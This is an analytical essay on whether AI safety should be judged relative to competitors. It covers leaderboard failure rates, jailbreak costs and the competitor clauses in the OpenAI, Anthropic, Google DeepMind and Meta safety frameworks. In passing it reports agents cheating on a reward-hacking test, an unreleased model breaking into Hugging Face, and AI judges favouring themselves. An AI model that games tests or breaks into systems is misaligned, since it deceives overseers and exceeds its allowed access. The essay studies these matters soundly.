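| Gray Swan's reward hacking test | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 62.8% |
| Gray Swan's November competition | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% | 30 | 11.4% |

If the 5.7 million attempts in the November competition had been split evenly among the 26 models, each model would have faced about 219,000. At a rate of 0.3 percent, even the hardest model to break would have failed more than 600 times.

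Whether a rate is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises and how bad a failure would be. Suppose a company can tolerate cheating in up to 1 percent of tasks like Gray Swan's. GPT-6.2 Astra meets that limit at 0.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Sol exceeds it at 1.1 percent. If the limit is 0.1 percent, every model on the list fails. A ranking puts GPT-6.2 Astra first in either case, so it doesn't show whether any model meets the company's limit. Readers who have the rates can also work out the ranking, but not the reverse.

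Comparing models is still useful because a failure rate is hard to interpret alone. A model that fails 4 percent of a very hard test may be safer than one that fails 1 percent of an easy test. When both take the same test, its difficulty affects them both. Comparison also helps with some grading errors. If an AI judge misses half of every model's failures, each published rate will be half the true rate, but the models will be in the right order. This works only if the judge misses the same share of each model's failures, and self-preference is one reason it might not.

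Rivals' results also show what is technically possible. If one developer's agent cheats in 18.6 percent of runs and another's cheats in 0.8 percent on the same test, the lower rate is strong evidence that current training methods can avoid the higher one. But if every model had failed in more than 15 percent of runs, the results would not show whether the problem was hard or no developer had tried to solve it.

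A leaderboard can publish a minimum standard beside its ranking so that first place is not treated as a pass. The research organization FAR.AI did this in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. A dollar cost is an absolute score, so readers can judge whether $300 is too little.

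The minimum standard depends more on what other developers do, because FAR.AI built it entirely from defenses they already use. This makes it hard for a company to call the standard impractical. But if the best existing defenses are inadequate, a developer could adopt all of them and still have an unsafe model.

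## Company safety rules that depend on competitors

FAR.AI's minimum standard rises when developers build better defenses. Some developers' safety frameworks contain rules that can loosen when a competitor's defenses are worse. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards it requires before training or releasing a model.

The usual justification for these rules is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that from what is already available. If the chance of a catastrophe is 4 percent without a new model and 5 percent with it, the marginal risk is 1 percentage point and the total risk is 5 percent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks most useful for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Marginal risk is pool-relative because the same model adds less risk if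 similar models are already available.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts them into two levels, High and Critical. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and it accepted three further conditions:

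- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

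The requirement to stay more protective prevents one kind of downward spiral. If companies A and B both follow it, they can't keep undercutting each other, because once A's safeguards are stronger than B's, B can't cite A's to justify weakening its own. But a company C without such a rule can lead both to weaken their safeguards. If C's safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts at misuse, A could lower its own to 91 percent. If C's then fall to 50 percent, A could go to 51. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent these reductions.

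In its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The three conditions OpenAI set for lowering its requirements do not apply to these decisions.

The framework may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and another, Astra, showed signs of Critical hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the High and Critical levels. Because the 2025 clause covers both levels, it could apply even to OpenAI's most dangerous models.

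### Anthropic

Anthropic's original policy had no such exception. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

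Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it makes this argument while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must disclose more in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

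Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report. If Anthropic decides that marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve it too.

The Risk Reports must also describe the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the aim as candor even when a model adds little marginal risk because competitors' models are worse. This is an advantage over a purely relative rule, since readers can see that the total risk is high even if Anthropic considers its own share small. Some safeguards don't depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

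Other commitments depend on competitors but make the rules stricter.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Delay as needed until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay as needed |
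| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The second commitment applies only if there is strong evidence about every highly capable competitor, so a single careless one can cancel it. Suppose four competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has to match them. If a fifth arrives with weak measures, Anthropic no longer has to match the first four, even though they haven't changed. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither commitment to delay applies.

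In April, Anthropic answered questions about the new wording by clarifying on its policy page that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The current text adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement of intent as they could to the original promise.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

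Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. In an earlier post about the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) presented its recommended security levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. In the February 2025 version, the company also warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's because it concerns other developers' failure to adopt protocols rather than a particular dangerous release.

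According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind can't make a model generally available until a corporate governance body approves its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes overall but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. The limited accountability matters more if a decision depends on competitors' behavior, which outsiders would want to check.

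Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and the company couldn't reduce the risk enough. The word "uniquely" makes the rule depend on competitors without mentioning them. If another company's model already enables the same outcome, Meta's model no longer meets that condition, even if it is just as dangerous as before. In the later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta commits to showing outsiders that its safeguards are sufficient.

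### How small increases add up

A limit on marginal risk can allow total risk to keep growing. Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent, and a rule lets a company release any model that adds no more than 3 percentage points to the existing risk. Five releases that each add 2 points would all be allowed, and together they would raise the risk to 11 percent.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
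|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 3% | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 5 | 9% | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

Every release passes, but the total risk rises by 10 points because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The rule would have blocked a single release that added 10 points, so it favors small steps. If five companies made one release each, all of them could truthfully say they had followed the rule.

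Measuring from a fixed date would solve this. If the 3-point limit applied to the last column, only the first release would pass. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed baselines for some capabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A competitor's release in 2026 doesn't change either baseline.

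These baselines determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards must be, so OpenAI's clause can still lower the required strength. The clause has no numerical limit and requires only that overall risk not "meaningfully" increase. If the company can't detect an increase of less than 3 points even with its best estimates, each step in the table will look harmless.

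### The case for competitor clauses

Anthropic's main argument is that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

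Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. Half of them ask company A's model, whose safeguards fail 1 percent of the time, and half ask company B's, whose safeguards fail 10 percent of the time. A's model helps 5 people and B's helps 50. If A withdraws its model and all its users move to B, the total number of people helped rises from 55 to 100. Withdrawing reduces the total only if fewer than one in ten of A's users switch.

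This is a good argument for keeping a well-protected model on the market, but a poor one for weakening its safeguards. If A stays and lets its failure rate rise to 5 percent, total successes rise from 55 to 75. Even if everyone A refuses then tries B once, weaker safeguards at A still lead to 18 more successes. Weakening them makes no difference only if B helps everyone who asks, as it might if people could download B's model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should therefore rule out most reductions in safeguards, if the company applies it strictly.

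A company might still want to lower a safeguard because safeguards are expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models increases the computing power they need by about 20 percent. If a competitor's release made a safeguard useless, the company could spend the money for it on one that still works.

### The case against

The strongest objection to these rules is that each company can use another's release to justify its own. Suppose the risk is 1 percent if neither of two companies releases a model, and 11 percent if either or both do. If both release, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the risk. Yet if both withdrew, the risk would fall by 10 percentage points. Under a rule based on marginal risk, which counts only the risk a company's own release adds, neither company is responsible for those 10 points.

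The word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition is therefore important, because a competitor's model may be unavoidable for one company acting alone but not for a government that regulates both. Anthropic accepts this and argues that third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for developers to act collectively, alongside government measures, to control the pace of development. Until such an agreement exists, a competitor clause lets a company act as though none were possible, which could make one harder to reach.

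The company that wants to release a model also judges how careful its competitors are, often without access to their safeguards. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its competitor scenarios applies. A company could easily underestimate a competitor's safeguards, especially when doing so would justify its own release.

OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism. The critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had tried to address the danger of a "race to the bottom" by requiring itself to stay more protective than the other developer. This would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Critics of Anthropic's rewrite objected that the original promise to pause had read as unconditional,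 so making it depend on others was a major change rather than a clarification.

Companies sometimes accept delays without waiting for competitors. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release in August and put its largest training run on hold. This is some evidence that acting alone can be practical. But the pause followed a serious incident at OpenAI, so it doesn't show that a company would hold back for months while others released similar models.

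### Grading companies instead of models

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, in which independent experts give AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. If the experts graded on a curve, the most careful company would get an A even if its practices were poor.

The grades appear to follow a fixed standard, since the best overall grade in the July 2025 edition was Anthropic's C+, and a strict curve would have produced an A. Reviewers may still judge a company partly by what others do, because the best existing practice shows what is possible. If reviewers expected less as companies relaxed their rules, the same C+ could come to mean weaker protection. Keeping the same written criteria in each edition would guard against this, much as the 2021 baseline does in OpenAI's framework.
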